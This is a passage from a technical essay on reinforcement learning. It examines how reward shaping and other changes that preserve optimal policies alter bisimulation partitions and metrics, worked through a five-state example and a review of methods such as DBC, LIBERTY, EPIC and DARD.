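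In the extreme case where the reward is zero everywhere, all states are bisimilar and every policy is optimal. After shaping with a random potential Φ, every policy is still optimal, but no two non-terminal states are bisimilar. The new distinctions between states come entirely from Φ.

Shaping splits none of the existing classes exactly when Φ is constant on each of them. A designed potential may meet this condition. For example, a potential based on the number of steps to a goal has the same value in any two cells equally far from the goal, so it may preserve the symmetries of a grid.

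- Suppose Φ is constant on each class and s and t are bisimilar. Every action gives them the same chance of reaching each class, so the average potential of the next state is the same. Φ(s) and Φ(t) are equal too, and so were the original rewards. The shaped rewards are therefore equal, and the old partition still satisfies both conditions for a bisimulation relation.
- Suppose instead that s and t are bisimilar both before and after shaping. Bisimilar states have equal optimal values, so V*(s) = V*(t) and also V*(s) − Φ(s) = V*(t) − Φ(t). Hence Φ(s) = Φ(t).

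*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves the related result that a partition is a bisimulation exactly when the Bellman update maps every function that is constant on its classes to another such function. If two states in one class have different chances of reaching some other class, the proof constructs a class-constant function whose expected next value differs between the two states. A potential built from that function would turn the difference in transitions into a difference in immediate reward.

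A class-constant potential splits no classes, but it may merge some. For example, the earlier potential, with Φ(h) = 2 and zero elsewhere, gives h the same rewards as p and q, so all three states now share a class.

Potentials from a neural network need not be constant on classes. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, combine shaping with a learned metric for agents that learn from images and rarely receive a reward. The potential of a state is its distance from an average of recently visited states, and the shaping term serves as a bonus for exploring. The metric compares predictions of the environment's reward, without the bonus. Their difficulty is the opposite of the one above, because all distances shrink to zero where the reward is zero for a long time, and the network then stops distinguishing states. They prevent this by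 comparing random samples from the predicted reward distribution, so that even states with the same prediction are some distance apart. Adding the bonus to the compared reward could also have kept the states apart, but the distances would then have depended on a potential computed from those same distances.

### The coarsest partition that shaping can reach

Shaping can separate states until each non-terminal state has its own class. It can merge states only as far as the advantage partition, which is the bisimulation partition we get by taking A* as the reward. This limit is the same whichever shaped version of the reward we start from.

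If two states s and t are bisimilar under any shaped version r' of the original reward, they have the same optimal value under r'. For each action, they also have the same expected reward and the same chance of reaching each class, so they have the same optimal action value. The optimal advantage A* is the optimal action value minus the optimal state value, so it is also equal in s and t for every action. Shaping leaves A* unchanged, so this is also the A* of the original reward. States in the same class of the partition for r' therefore share A* and have matching transitions, which makes the partition a bisimulation relation for the reward A*. The advantage partition comes from the largest such relation, so every class of the partition for r' lies inside one class of the advantage partition.

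Shaping with Φ = V* also reaches this limit, since the shaped expected reward is then A*. V* is zero in any terminal states, so it is an admissible potential.

If there are no terminal states, the partitions that shaping can produce are exactly the bisimulation relations for the reward A*, not only the largest one. The argument above shows that no others are possible. We can produce any of them by shaping A* with a potential that is constant within each of its classes and different for each class. By the rule above, none of these classes splits. No two merge either, because the optimal value under A* is zero everywhere, so after shaping it is minus the potential, which differs between classes.

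Choosing Φ = V* gives the coarsest partition, and so does any potential that differs from V* by a function that is constant on each advantage class. In the five-state example, V* is 1, 1, 3, 1 and 0 in p, q, h, k and g. Subtracting the potential with Φ(h) = 2 and Φ = 0 elsewhere leaves 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. This difference is constant on {p,q,h}, so that potential also gives the coarsest partition.

Only V*, used as the shaping potential, makes all optimal values zero. Mustafin and colleagues call such an MDP normal, and an agent can act optimally in it by looking only at immediate rewards. Baroncini and colleagues prove that each reward has exactly one shaped version of this kind. Both groups' algorithms approach it through a series of small shaping steps. Every step preserves the optimal policies, but the final partition may be quite different from the initial one.

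Scaling and S'-redistribution do not change this result. Under the combined class of changes that preserve the ranking of all policies, the advantage becomes cA*, which gives the same partition as A*.

### Keeping only the optimal actions

Optimality-preserving transformations can merge even more states, because they may change the size of each loss. The coarsest partition they can reach is the optimal-action partition. This is the coarsest partition in which states in the same class have the same set of optimal actions and matching transition probabilities into each class.

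One reward change gives every optimal action a reward of 0 and every other action −1. Two states then have the same rewards for every action exactly when they have the same set of optimal actions, so the bisimulation partition for this reward is the optimal-action partition. The same actions remain optimal. This reward corresponds to Ψ = 0 in the definition by Skalse and colleagues, because it is never above zero and equals zero only for optimal actions.

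No other reward with the same optimal actions gives a coarser partition. If s and t are bisimilar under such a reward, they have the same optimal action values and therefore the same optimal actions. For each action, they also have the same probability of moving into each class. The partition for that reward is therefore a bisimulation relation for the 0/−1 reward, so it cannot be coarser than the optimal-action partition.

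*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a similar distance, the policy similarity metric, which replaces the reward gap with a gap between optimal policies. The metric compares what happens later only under optimal behaviour, whereas the optimal-action partition requires transitions to match for every action, including suboptimal ones.

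### The five states under five rewards

The table gives the rewards for go and stay in each state, in that order. Potentials not listed are zero.

| Reward | p | q | h | k | g | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | {p,q}, {h}, {k}, {g} |
| Φ(p) = 1 | 0, −1/2 | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | {p}, {q}, {h}, {k}, {g} |
| Φ(q) = 1, Φ(h) = 2 | 1, 0 | 0, −1/2 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | {p,h}, {q}, {k}, {g} |
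| Φ = V* | 0, −1/2 | 0, −1/2 | 0, −1/2 | 0, −3/2 | 0, 0 | {p,q,h}, {k}, {g} |
| 0 if optimal, −1 if not | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | {p,q,h,k}, {g} |

In each row, states with identical rewards also have matching transitions, since go leads to g and stay leads back into the same class. Grouping states by reward therefore gives the partition.

Under the original reward, p matches q but not h, while with Φ(q) = 1 and Φ(h) = 2, it matches h but not q. Both rewards have the same optimal actions and the same advantages. Their partitions differ but each has four classes, so neither refines the other. Transferring values from p to a state in a new model could therefore match p with a different state under each reward, even though the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

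Shaping can divide p, q and h into classes in any way, but it can never merge one of them with k or g, whose advantages differ from theirs. There are five ways to divide three states into classes, so shaping can produce five partitions of this MDP. Optimality-preserving transformations can also merge k with p, q or h, so they can produce fifteen partitions, one for each way to divide four states. State g stays in its own class because both of its actions are optimal.

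The distances from p to the other states change as well:

| Reward | to q | to h | to k | to g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Φ(p) = 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Φ(q) = 1, Φ(h) = 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Φ = V* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 if optimal, −1 if not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For example, let Φ(p) = 1 and compare p with q. Under go, the rewards differ by 1 and both states lead to g. Under stay, the rewards differ by 1/2 and the next states are again p and q, whose distance is weighted by 1/2. The distance d(p,q) is the larger of 1 and 1/2 + d(p,q)/2, so d(p,q) = 1.

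The same potential halves the distance between p and k, from 2 to 1. Shaping can thus move a state farther from its twin and closer to a state with a different advantage. In the last row, the distance from p to g is 2, twice the original, although the partition is coarser. This value is arbitrary, since it would be 20 if suboptimal actions earned −10 instead of −1.

### How far shaping can move two states

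A bisimulation distance is never smaller than the difference in optimal values. Shaping turns V* into V* − Φ, so the distance d' under the shaped reward satisfies

d'(s,t) ≥ |V*(s) − V*(t) − Φ(s) + Φ(t)|.

We can make the right-hand side as large as we like by choosing a large enough Φ(s), so the distance between two non-terminal states has no upper limit. In the example, setting Φ(p) = M for any positive M makes the distance between p and q exactly M.

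A small potential, on the other hand, has a limited effect. Let S be the difference between the largest and smallest values of Φ. In the gap between two shaped rewards, the term Φ(s) − Φ(t) is at most S in size, and the average potentials of the two successor distributions also differ by at most S. Shaping therefore changes each reward gap by at most (1 + γ)S. The metric adds up such gaps over time with discounting, so no distance changes by more than

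(1 + γ)S/(1 − γ).

With γ = 1/2 this is 3S, and with γ = 0.99 it is 199S. An arbitrarily small potential can split blocks of the partition, but the states it separates remain close. Merging states whose distance is below a threshold can therefore tolerate some shaping, though the potentials may have to be very small at the discount factors common in practice.

Rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, as Ferns and colleagues do, does not solve the problem with large potentials. We treat g as an ordinary state and use their weights, which halve every distance when γ = 1/2. The original rewards run from −1 to 3, so rescaling divides the distances by a further 4. At a threshold of ε = 0.1, only p and q merge, since the smallest non-zero distance is 1/8.

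Now let Φ(p) = 38. The rewards of p become −37 and −19, so the rewards run from −37 to 3 and rescaling divides by 40. None of the other four states can lead to p, so the distances among them are still at most 4, or 0.05 after rescaling and halving. State p is at least 38 from each of them, or 0.475 after rescaling and halving. The same threshold now merges q, h, k and g and leaves p on its own. This groups h with g, where either action is optimal, and separates p from a state that differs from it only in potential. Ferns and colleagues' bound on the error from merging still holds, but in the original units it is ten times looser.

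### When actions may change names

So far, an action in s has had to match the action of the same name in t. The results on the coarsest partitions also hold for the looser equivalence described by Taylor and colleagues, in which an action in s may match an action with a different name in t.

Suppose s and t are equivalent in this sense under some shaped reward. By the same induction as before, they have the same optimal value, because the best action in each has a counterpart of equal value in the other. An action and its counterpart also have the same optimal action value, and so the same advantage. The classes therefore satisfy the looser conditions with A* as the reward, and Φ = V* again gives the coarsest partition that shaping can reach. Under any optimality-preserving transformation, an action and its counterpart are either both optimal or both suboptimal, so the 0/−1 reward again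 gives the coarsest partition that any such transformation can reach.

Renaming actions can merge states that reward changes alone cannot. Castro gives an example of two states that have equal optimal values but are far apart in bisimulation distance. Action a is optimal in one state and action b in the other. If actions must match by name, every reward that preserves these optimal actions keeps the states separate. Matching a with b reduces their distance to zero without changing the reward.

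Baroncini and colleagues prove a counterpart to the rule about class-constant potentials for symmetries, which are ways of exchanging states and actions that leave rewards and transitions unchanged. They show that shaping preserves a symmetry if and only if the potential is equal on all the states that the symmetry exchanges. Their example is a ring of three states in which moving to the second state earns 0 and every other move earns −1. Exchanging the first and third states, and left with right, is a symmetry of this ring, so shaping preserves it only if the first and third states have the same potential.

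The closest published result to those above is by Joosten and Küfer, who combine reward changes with renaming. They call a symmetry hidden if it appears only after changing the rewards in a way that preserves the optimal policies, or after renaming states and actions. Their example is a newsvendor who decides each day how many papers to buy. Demand differs from each day's forecast by a random amount, and unsold papers are worthless. Each day is a state, and the discount factor is zero because an order has no effect on later days. Suppose a paper costs 5 and sells for 7, and the forecasts for three days are 10, 20 and 15. If demand matches the forecast, ordering the forecast amount earns 20, 40 and 30. The rewards differ from day to day, so in general no two days are equivalent.

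Joosten and Küfer subtract from each reward what the newsvendor would have earned by ordering the forecast amount, and label each order by its difference from the forecast. The reward for ordering one paper more than the forecast is then 2 if demand exceeds the forecast and −5 otherwise, every day. If demand's deviation from the forecast has the same distribution every day, infinitely many days collapse into one state.

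When the discount factor is zero, their subtraction changes expected rewards in the same way as shaping whose potential is the expected profit of the forecast order. They expect an adjusted reward change to work for larger discount factors. A possible adjustment follows from a lemma that Baroncini and colleagues take from Mustafin and colleagues. By this lemma, shaping with the value function of any fixed policy turns the reward into the advantage relative to that policy. One could then choose a policy that is easy to evaluate, whereas Φ = V* requires solving the problem first.

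Joosten and Küfer leave open how far such a reduction can go, but for finite MDPs the limit follows from the argument above. No hidden symmetry merges more states than the 0/−1 reward does with renaming. In a second version of their problem, the deviations follow a five-day cycle, and their method reduces the problem to five states, one for each weekday. The 0/−1 reward would reduce it to one state, provided that each weekday has at least one suboptimal order, because every order leads to the next day and is either optimal or not. But the newsvendor would already have to know the best order for every day to write down that reward.

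## The view that the reward as given should decide

Standard practice is to compute the bisimulation partition or metric from the reward that comes with the MDP. A supporter of this practice need not see a defect if another reward with the same optimal policies gives a different partition. Bisimulation is meant to predict rewards and values in one state from those in another, and shaping changes both.

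Bisimulation preserves more than optimal behaviour. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) describes it as grouping only states that yield the same rewards under any sequence of actions. States p and k in the five-state example have the same optimal action and the same optimal value, but staying forever gives a return of 0 in p and −2 in k. An optimal agent never stays, but a half-trained agent might, so predicting its return requires distinguishing the two states.

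### The value-difference bound

Ferns and colleagues wanted distances that were informative about optimal values, and they based the form of their metric on the Bellman optimality equation. That equation implies that V*(s) and V*(t) differ by at most the largest value, over all actions, of the reward gap plus γ times the gap in expected next values. The metric keeps the reward gap and replaces the gap in expected next values with a Wasserstein distance.

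The bound |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s,t) follows by induction. Let Vₙ and dₙ be the estimates of V* and d after n rounds. The bound holds for V₀ and d₀ because both are zero everywhere. Suppose it also holds for Vₙ and dₙ.

1. Moving probability p from state x to state y changes the expected value of Vₙ by at most p·dₙ(x,y). The cheapest way to turn one successor distribution into the other therefore changes it by at most W(dₙ).
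2. For each action, the bracketed terms in the Bellman equations for s and t then differ by at most |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + γW(dₙ).
3. The maxima of the two brackets differ by no more than the largest difference for a single action, which is dₙ₊₁(s,t). So the bound also holds after n + 1 rounds, and therefore in the limit.

The proof works for any reward, but V* and d must come from the same one. With Φ = V*, the distance between h and p is 0, although their original values are 3 and 1. Since the original value is the shaped value plus Φ, the distance d' under a shaped reward guarantees only that

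|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d'(s,t) + |Φ(s) − Φ(t)|.

The original values matter whenever somebody has to make a choice that is not an action in the MDP. Suppose an operator can start the agent in h instead of p by giving up 1 unit of reward. Under the original reward, this raises the return from 1 to 3, for a net gain of 1. After shaping with Φ(h) = 2, both states have a value of 1, so the same choice appears to be a net loss of 1. An agent that moved to h would collect γΦ(h) on the transition, which would make up for the lower value of h, but the operator's choice does not add this term. On this view, the two partitions do not conflict, because each is correct for the values of its own reward.

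### Shaping as a starting guess

Shaping also changes how an agent learns. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a). After each step it moves one entry part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) for every action in s.

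Given the same experiences, the two learners make identical updates. The first learner's error is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a).

The second learner lacks the shaping term, but its estimate for s' is higher by Φ(s') and its estimate for s is higher by Φ(s), so its error is the same. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ. For example, let Φ(h) = 2 and let all the first learner's estimates start at zero. When the first learner goes from h to g, it receives a shaped reward of 1 and its error is 1. The second learner starts with an estimate of 2 for h and receives the unshaped reward of 3, so its error is also 1.

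The two learners also behave alike if their choices depend only on differences between the estimates within a state. Wiewiora points out that almost all policies in use meet this condition, including the greedy policy and the common ways of adding random exploration. The potential can still greatly affect learning time. In tasks where the agent must find a goal, search time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low. In deterministic environments, optimistic initial estimates keep the search time polynomial.

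Because a shaping term acts as a starting guess about values, a supporter of the original reward can also argue that it belongs to the learner rather than the task. A partition based on the shaped reward could separate two states merely because the learner began with different guesses about them. When the states are discrete, Wiewiora recommends putting the potential into the table of initial values. The agent then learns exactly as it would with shaping, while the reward and the partition stay the same. In continuous state spaces, where there is no table, Wiewiora thinks shaping may still have some benefit.

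### Distances under a single policy

The metric's maximum over all actions is hard to compute in large problems and is also the source of its pessimism. Castro therefore proposed on-policy bisimulation, which compares states only under a given policy π. Let r^π(s) be the expected reward in s when π chooses the action, and let W(d_π) compare the resulting distributions over next states. The on-policy metric satisfies

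d_π(s,t) = |r^π(s) − r^π(t)| + γW(d_π).

Castro proves that d_π bounds differences in the policy's values, |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d_π(s,t). The proof uses the same induction as above, without the maxima. In the five-state example, suppose π chooses *go* in every state. The distance between p and k falls from 2 to 0 because the penalty for staying in k no longer counts, while the distance between p and h remains 2.

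The on-policy metric is even more sensitive to shaping than the original one. Shaping with V^π turns the reward into the advantage relative to π, which averages zero over the actions that π chooses in any state. All on-policy distances are therefore zero, whatever the dynamics. With Φ = V*, the metric for an optimal policy merges all five states of the example, while the metric with all actions still gives three classes. An accurate value estimate is a good potential for speeding up learning, but it would erase nearly every distinction between states if the same shaped reward were also used in an on-policy metric.

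### Reward scale and sparsity in learned metrics

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), the method of Zhang and colleagues, applies the on-policy metric to images. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into a vector, as in the learned metrics discussed earlier. The aim is to keep what matters for the task and drop details such as clouds in a driving scene. For two recorded steps i and j with vectors zᵢ and zⱼ, the encoder minimises

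( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW₂ )².

Here W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula for normal distributions. It compares the next vectors that a learned dynamics model predicts. Training alternates between the encoder, the policy and the dynamics model.

This loss uses the recorded rewards directly, and the same rewards train the value estimates. If an engineer adds a shaping term to the recorded reward, the target distances also change. Doubling every reward doubles the targets. If all recorded rewards are equal, as they may be early in training before the agent has found any reward, the target is only γ times the distance between predicted next vectors. Repeated training then pulls all the vectors together.

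In 2021, *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* proved that the on-policy distance between two states is at most c_R/(1 − c_T) times the largest gap in expected reward between states under the current policy, where c_R and c_T are the weights on the reward and transition terms. If the policy earns the same expected reward in every state, all distances are therefore zero, even if other actions would reveal differences. The original metric avoids this because it covers every action.

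The opposite failure is also possible. A learned dynamics model can predict next vectors that lie farther apart than any real ones. The encoder then stretches its vectors to match, and the model's next predictions may lie even farther apart. This happened to DBC in a test where the agent had to balance a pole and earned a reward only within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC failed, while soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm without a bisimulation loss, solved the task. Limiting the length of the vectors kept them stable and let DBC match soft actor-critic. When the experimenters added irrelevant random numbers to the observations, soft actor-critic failed too, but DBC with both the limit and a bonus for exploring still succeeded.

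The bonus rewards the agent for reaching states that its dynamics model predicts badly. The policy and the metric both use a reward that includes the bonus, so the successful combination computed distances from more than the task's reward. Unlike potential shaping, such a bonus can change which policy is optimal while it lasts, though according to the paper, it should fade as predictions improve. In a second task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, every method without the bonus earned close to nothing. Because the bonus also leads the agent to explore, these results don't show how much of the gain came from better distances.

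### Larger tests in 2025

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compared five metric-learning methods with two baselines on 370 combinations of simulated control tasks and noise. They used 12 random seeds where the agent received numerical measurements and 5 where it received images. DBC consistently did worst. Both baselines, soft actor-critic and DeepMDP, did well, even though DeepMDP doesn't learn distances and instead trains its encoder to predict rewards and the encoder's own next vector.

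Rescaling the vectors to a standard size often mattered more than learning distances. On one of the harder tasks, turning an object with a simulated finger, rescaling raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000. SimSR, the best metric method on numerical observations, scored 885 without rescaling and 917 with it, while DBC stayed below 100 either way. SimSR also trains its encoder to predict the next vector, which Luo and colleagues found crucial to its success in noisy tasks.

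To isolate the effect of the metric, they trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone while a soft actor-critic agent collected the data. They checked whether observations that differed only in irrelevant noise received similar vectors. The metric loss filtered out some noise, but less than training the encoder to predict its own next vector did. Adding an explicit metric loss helped only marginally.

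These results weaken the practical case for learned bisimulation distances, but they are weak evidence about which reward to use. Luo and colleagues prove that the exact metric ignores irrelevant noise completely, but the methods they tested only approximate on-policy versions of it. For example, the on-policy metric is defined for the current policy, but the training data contain rewards collected under earlier policies.

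*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that no fixed weighting of reward gaps against later differences suits every task and stage of training, so it lets the agent learn the weights. It also compares state-action pairs instead of states alone. The experiments used nine image-based tasks with three seeds each. Two existing metric methods, MICo and SimSR, each scored below the same learning algorithm without a metric on seven of the tasks. With both changes, MICo beat that algorithm on eight tasks and SimSR beat it on all nine. On a task that involved reaching a small target, MICo's score rose from 307 to 963. In an ablation on three of the tasks, removing either change usually lowered the score.

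But with learned weights, the value bound may no longer hold, and that bound is the main argument for using the reward as given. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* proves that the bound still holds, up to a factor c_R, if the weight on the transition term is at least γ. With a smaller weight, the bound needs an added error term. The 2025 method starts with a transition weight of 0.5. At that weight, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error term is 196. Two values can differ by at most 100, so the bound adds no constraint. The better scores therefore do not show that the distances accurately reflect differences in value.

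Neither 2025 study compares two rewards that make the same policies optimal, so neither tests directly what shaping does to a learned representation.

### Potentials built from the metric

Some methods build the shaping potential from a bisimulation metric, which can be defined on either the original reward or the shaped one. *Efficient Potential-based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Inverse Dynamic Bisimulation Metric* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposes LIBERTY, whose potential is a state's bisimulation distance from the starting state. The agent earns a bonus for moving to states that differ more from where it began. LIBERTY defines the metric on the original reward and trains the agent on the shaped one. The metric of Liang and colleagues, described earlier, also leaves out the bonus.

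The five-state example shows why the metric should not use the shaped reward here. Suppose g is an ordinary state, the agent starts in p, and Φ is the distance from p, so that Φ(p) = 0. Under the shaped reward, going earns 1 + ½Φ(g) in p and ½Φ(g) − Φ(g) = −½Φ(g) in g. These rewards differ by 1 + Φ(g), and both states lead to g, so the distance between p and g must be at least 1 + Φ(g). No solution exists, because this distance is Φ(g) by definition. Recomputing the potential and the metric in turn would increase Φ(g) by at least 1 each time. Under the original reward, the distance is 1.

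Whether the metric makes a good potential is a separate question, and much of LIBERTY's advantage came from a term it adds to the metric rather than from the part that depends on reward. The added term compares the actions that a network infers from pairs of successive states. Wang and colleagues tested LIBERTY on six simulated robots that received their accumulated reward only every 10 or every 40 steps, and it had the highest score in 9 of these 12 cases. Without the action term, it scored below RIDE, a method that uses ordinary distances between learned vectors, in 10 of the 12.

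Liang and colleagues compare reward predictions that cover several future steps, so their metric also departs from the literal reward. Without the exploration bonus, these predictions worked better than the environment's own rewards on most of the three sparse-reward robot tasks. Averaged over three seeds, the full method succeeded 98% of the time at pushing an object back to a target, compared with 65% for RAP, an earlier bisimulation method.

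Their proof that the bonus preserves optimal policies assumes a potential that depends only on the state, but the potential they compute also depends on the action and on averages over the current batch of data. Even with a fixed batch, the shaping rewards along a path would sum to −Φ(s₀,a₀), which depends on the agent's first action, so the usual guarantee does not apply. LIBERTY's potential is the distance from the start, which is generally not zero in a terminal state. In a task that ends, the potential would have to be set to zero there to preserve optimal policies.

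### When the shaping term was only an aid

Suppose an engineer adds a potential with Φ(q) = 1 and Φ(h) = 2 just to speed up training. As the earlier table shows, p was equivalent to q before the change and is equivalent to h after it. Nobody has changed their mind about what the agent should do, so it seems wrong that a training aid should change which states count as equivalent.

A supporter of the reward as given can reply that the shaping term changes the values of states. It lowers the value of q from 1 to 0 and that of h from 3 to 1, so anyone who used the shaped values to forecast the original return would be wrong by exactly Φ. The partition changed because the quantities it is meant to predict changed. If the engineer wants to predict the original return, the metric should use the original reward. LIBERTY shows that an agent can train on one reward while its metric uses another.

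This reply works for someone who needs values but is weaker for someone who only wants to transfer a policy. States h and p have the same advantages, so an agent can treat them alike without loss, but they are not bisimilar under the original reward because h has a higher value.

One could also keep the original values without keeping h and p in separate classes, by merging the two states under the reward shaped by V*, storing Φ separately, and adding it back whenever someone needs a value. But storing V* for every state would lose much of the benefit of merging states, and it would not determine what Φ should be in the states of a new model.

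The reply also depends on a record of which part of the reward was the training aid, because this can't be determined from the numbers alone. The column that includes the potential could just as well be the original, and the other column a shaped version made by subtracting the same shaping term. If only one column survives, "the reward as given" means whichever version the engineer happened to save. Getting the same correspondence from either column would require a rule that turns both into the same reward before comparing states.

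## The view that rewards should first be put in a standard form

Measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent quantities such as length, temperature or preference, gives a reason for using such a rule. The numbers on a scale are partly conventional, since the same temperature has different values in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Measurement theorists therefore call a statement about the numbers meaningful only if it stays true, or stays false, under every admissible change of scale. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" is not meaningful in this sense, because 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. By contrast, "The temperature rose twice as much today as yesterday" is meaningful, because converting to Fahrenheit multiplies both rises by 9/5.

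Suppose the admissible changes to a reward are those that preserve the ranking of all policies, namely shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution. These changes can alter which states are bisimilar. In the five-state example, p is bisimilar to q under the original reward and to h under a shaped one. These reward changes cannot alter which states share an advantage class, because they can at most multiply A* by a positive constant.

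Skalse and colleagues make a similar comparison with utilities for one-off choices. Two utility functions give the same preferences between lotteries exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Setting a chosen option's utility to zero and rescaling the rest to a fixed size therefore reduces all functions with the same preferences to a single one. Rewards differ somewhat because policies cannot produce every lottery over paths. With fewer lotteries to rank, more reward changes preserve the ranking, which is why S'-redistribution is among them.

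### Fixing a gauge

Physicists face the same kind of redundancy. In classical mechanics, a function called the Lagrangian determines how a system moves. Adding the time derivative of a function of position and time to the Lagrangian changes its total along any path only by an amount that depends on the path's endpoints, so the system moves as before. This change is a gauge transformation, and Jenner and colleagues treat potential shaping as its counterpart, with optimal behaviour in place of physical motion. They warn that the analogy is imperfect, since an MDP has discrete time steps and random transitions. Fixing a gauge means choosing one description from all the equivalent ones, as a standard form does for rewards.

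The analogy can be read to mean that the choice of rule is a convention, like which side of the road to drive on, so any rule will do if everyone uses the same one. A shared rule would solve the engineer's problem, since it would no longer matter which reward column survived. It would also have stopped the potential of 38 in the earlier example from distorting which states a fixed threshold merges.

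But physicists can choose a gauge freely because their predictions, such as where a planet will be next year, are the same in every gauge. In contrast, two rules may turn the same reward into shaped versions with different partitions.

The measurement criterion does not determine which rule to use either. "s and t are bisimilar once the reward is in standard form" is true for all shaped versions of a reward or for none, so it meets the criterion whatever the standard form is. Similarly, adding "in degrees Celsius" makes "today is twice as warm as yesterday" meaningful. The criterion rules out bisimilarity under an arbitrary version of the reward, but it allows every rule that gives the same result for all shaped versions.

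The papers that propose such rules use them to measure how different two rewards are. Here we derive how the rules affect bisimulation between states.

### EPIC: averaging over all transitions

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, wanted to check whether a reward learned from human data matches the intended one. The usual check is to train an agent on the learned reward and watch what it does. But the agent may do badly because of the training rather than the reward, and it may do well even though the reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly chooses A when it can, but when A is unavailable it chooses C, the user's least preferred option.

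Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the two rewards directly, using a distance they call EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It should be zero for rewards that differ only by shaping, since, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) puts the rationale, such rewards yield the same optimal policies. EPIC first replaces each reward by

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

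Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving s when the action and the successor state are drawn independently from two fixed distributions, and M is the average of m over all states. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, it lowers both R(s,a,s') and m(s) by 1, and the two changes cancel. A change in the potential of s' cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any leftover constant. EPIC then defines the distance between the two standardised rewards as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation. Multiplying either reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change ρ.

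The formula is a case of shaping. In an imaginary world where every action carries the agent to a random state, an agent that picks its actions at random has the value function m(s) + γM/(1 − γ), and shaping R with this potential gives exactly C(R). The imaginary world does not depend on the real dynamics. Gleave and colleagues wanted this independence because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible when the agent is in use. They prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward, even under new dynamics, provided the comparison covers the transitions that occur there.

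In the five-state example, with equal weight on all actions and states, the original reward has m(p) = m(q) = 1/2 and m(g) = 0. Leaving out the constant −γM, EPIC assigns a reward of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 to going from p and 0 + ½·½ − ½ = −1/4 to staying there. State q gets the same two rewards, so p and q remain bisimilar.

Now take the shaped reward with Φ(p) = 1. If we write it as a function of the successor state, EPIC recovers the same result. But suppose we average it over successors and record only one number per action, 0 for going from p and −1/2 for staying. Then m(p) = −1/4, and EPIC gives p the pair (1/4, −3/8) while q keeps (1/2, −1/4), so p and q fall into different classes. The averaging is an S'-redistribution, and Skalse and colleagues point out that EPIC does not remove these.

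The reward for an impossible transition can split the states in the same way. Suppose we add 10 to the original reward for going from q and landing in h. That transition never happens, because going always leads to g. But EPIC's average assigns probability 1/2 to the action and 1/5 to the landing state, so m(q) rises by 1, which has the same effect on the partition as shaping with a potential of 1 at q.

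### DARD: averaging over likely transitions

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object to EPIC's use of impossible transitions for a practical reason. A reward learned from data is unreliable far from that data, and no home robot has ever supplied data on teleporting across a room. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws successor states from a model of the environment:

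C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[ γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'') ].

A is a random action, S' is the state it leads to from s, and S'' is the state it leads to from s'. The result is the same for every shaped version of R. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of policies trained on learned rewards more accurately than EPIC did.

Skalse and colleagues note that the last term depends on both s and s' in a way that no shaping term can, so DARD may produce a reward that is not a shaped version of the original. They leave open whether the new reward ranks policies in the same order.

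A small example shows that it need not. Let γ = 1/2. In state x, action a leads to u and action b leads to z. Every action leads from u to v, from v to z, and from z back to z. The reward is 4 for leaving v and 0 otherwise, whatever the successor. In x, action a is worth ¼·4 = 1 and action b is worth 0. DARD transforms the rewards as follows:

- Leaving x earns 0 by either action, because neither x nor any state one step away from it pays anything.
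- Leaving u earns 0 + ½·4 − 0 − ½·4 = 0.
- Leaving v earns 4 + 0 − 4 − 0 = 0.
- Staying in z earns 0.

Every transition that can occur now has a reward of zero, so all policies are optimal and all four states are bisimilar. No shaped version of the original reward could merge x with z, because only x has a suboptimal action. Applying DARD before comparing states can therefore remove the information about the task from the reward.

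### Levelling with a policy's values

*STARC*, by Skalse and colleagues, sets stricter conditions for the rule that puts rewards in standard form, called a canonicalisation function c. The function must be linear, and c(R) may differ from R only by shaping and S'-redistribution. Two rewards must also have the same standard form exactly when they differ only by those changes. EPIC and DARD don't meet these conditions because neither removes S'-redistribution. A later step divides c(R) by its size to remove positive scaling.

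Their simplest example is value-adjusted levelling. One picks a policy π, keeps it fixed for all rewards, and sets

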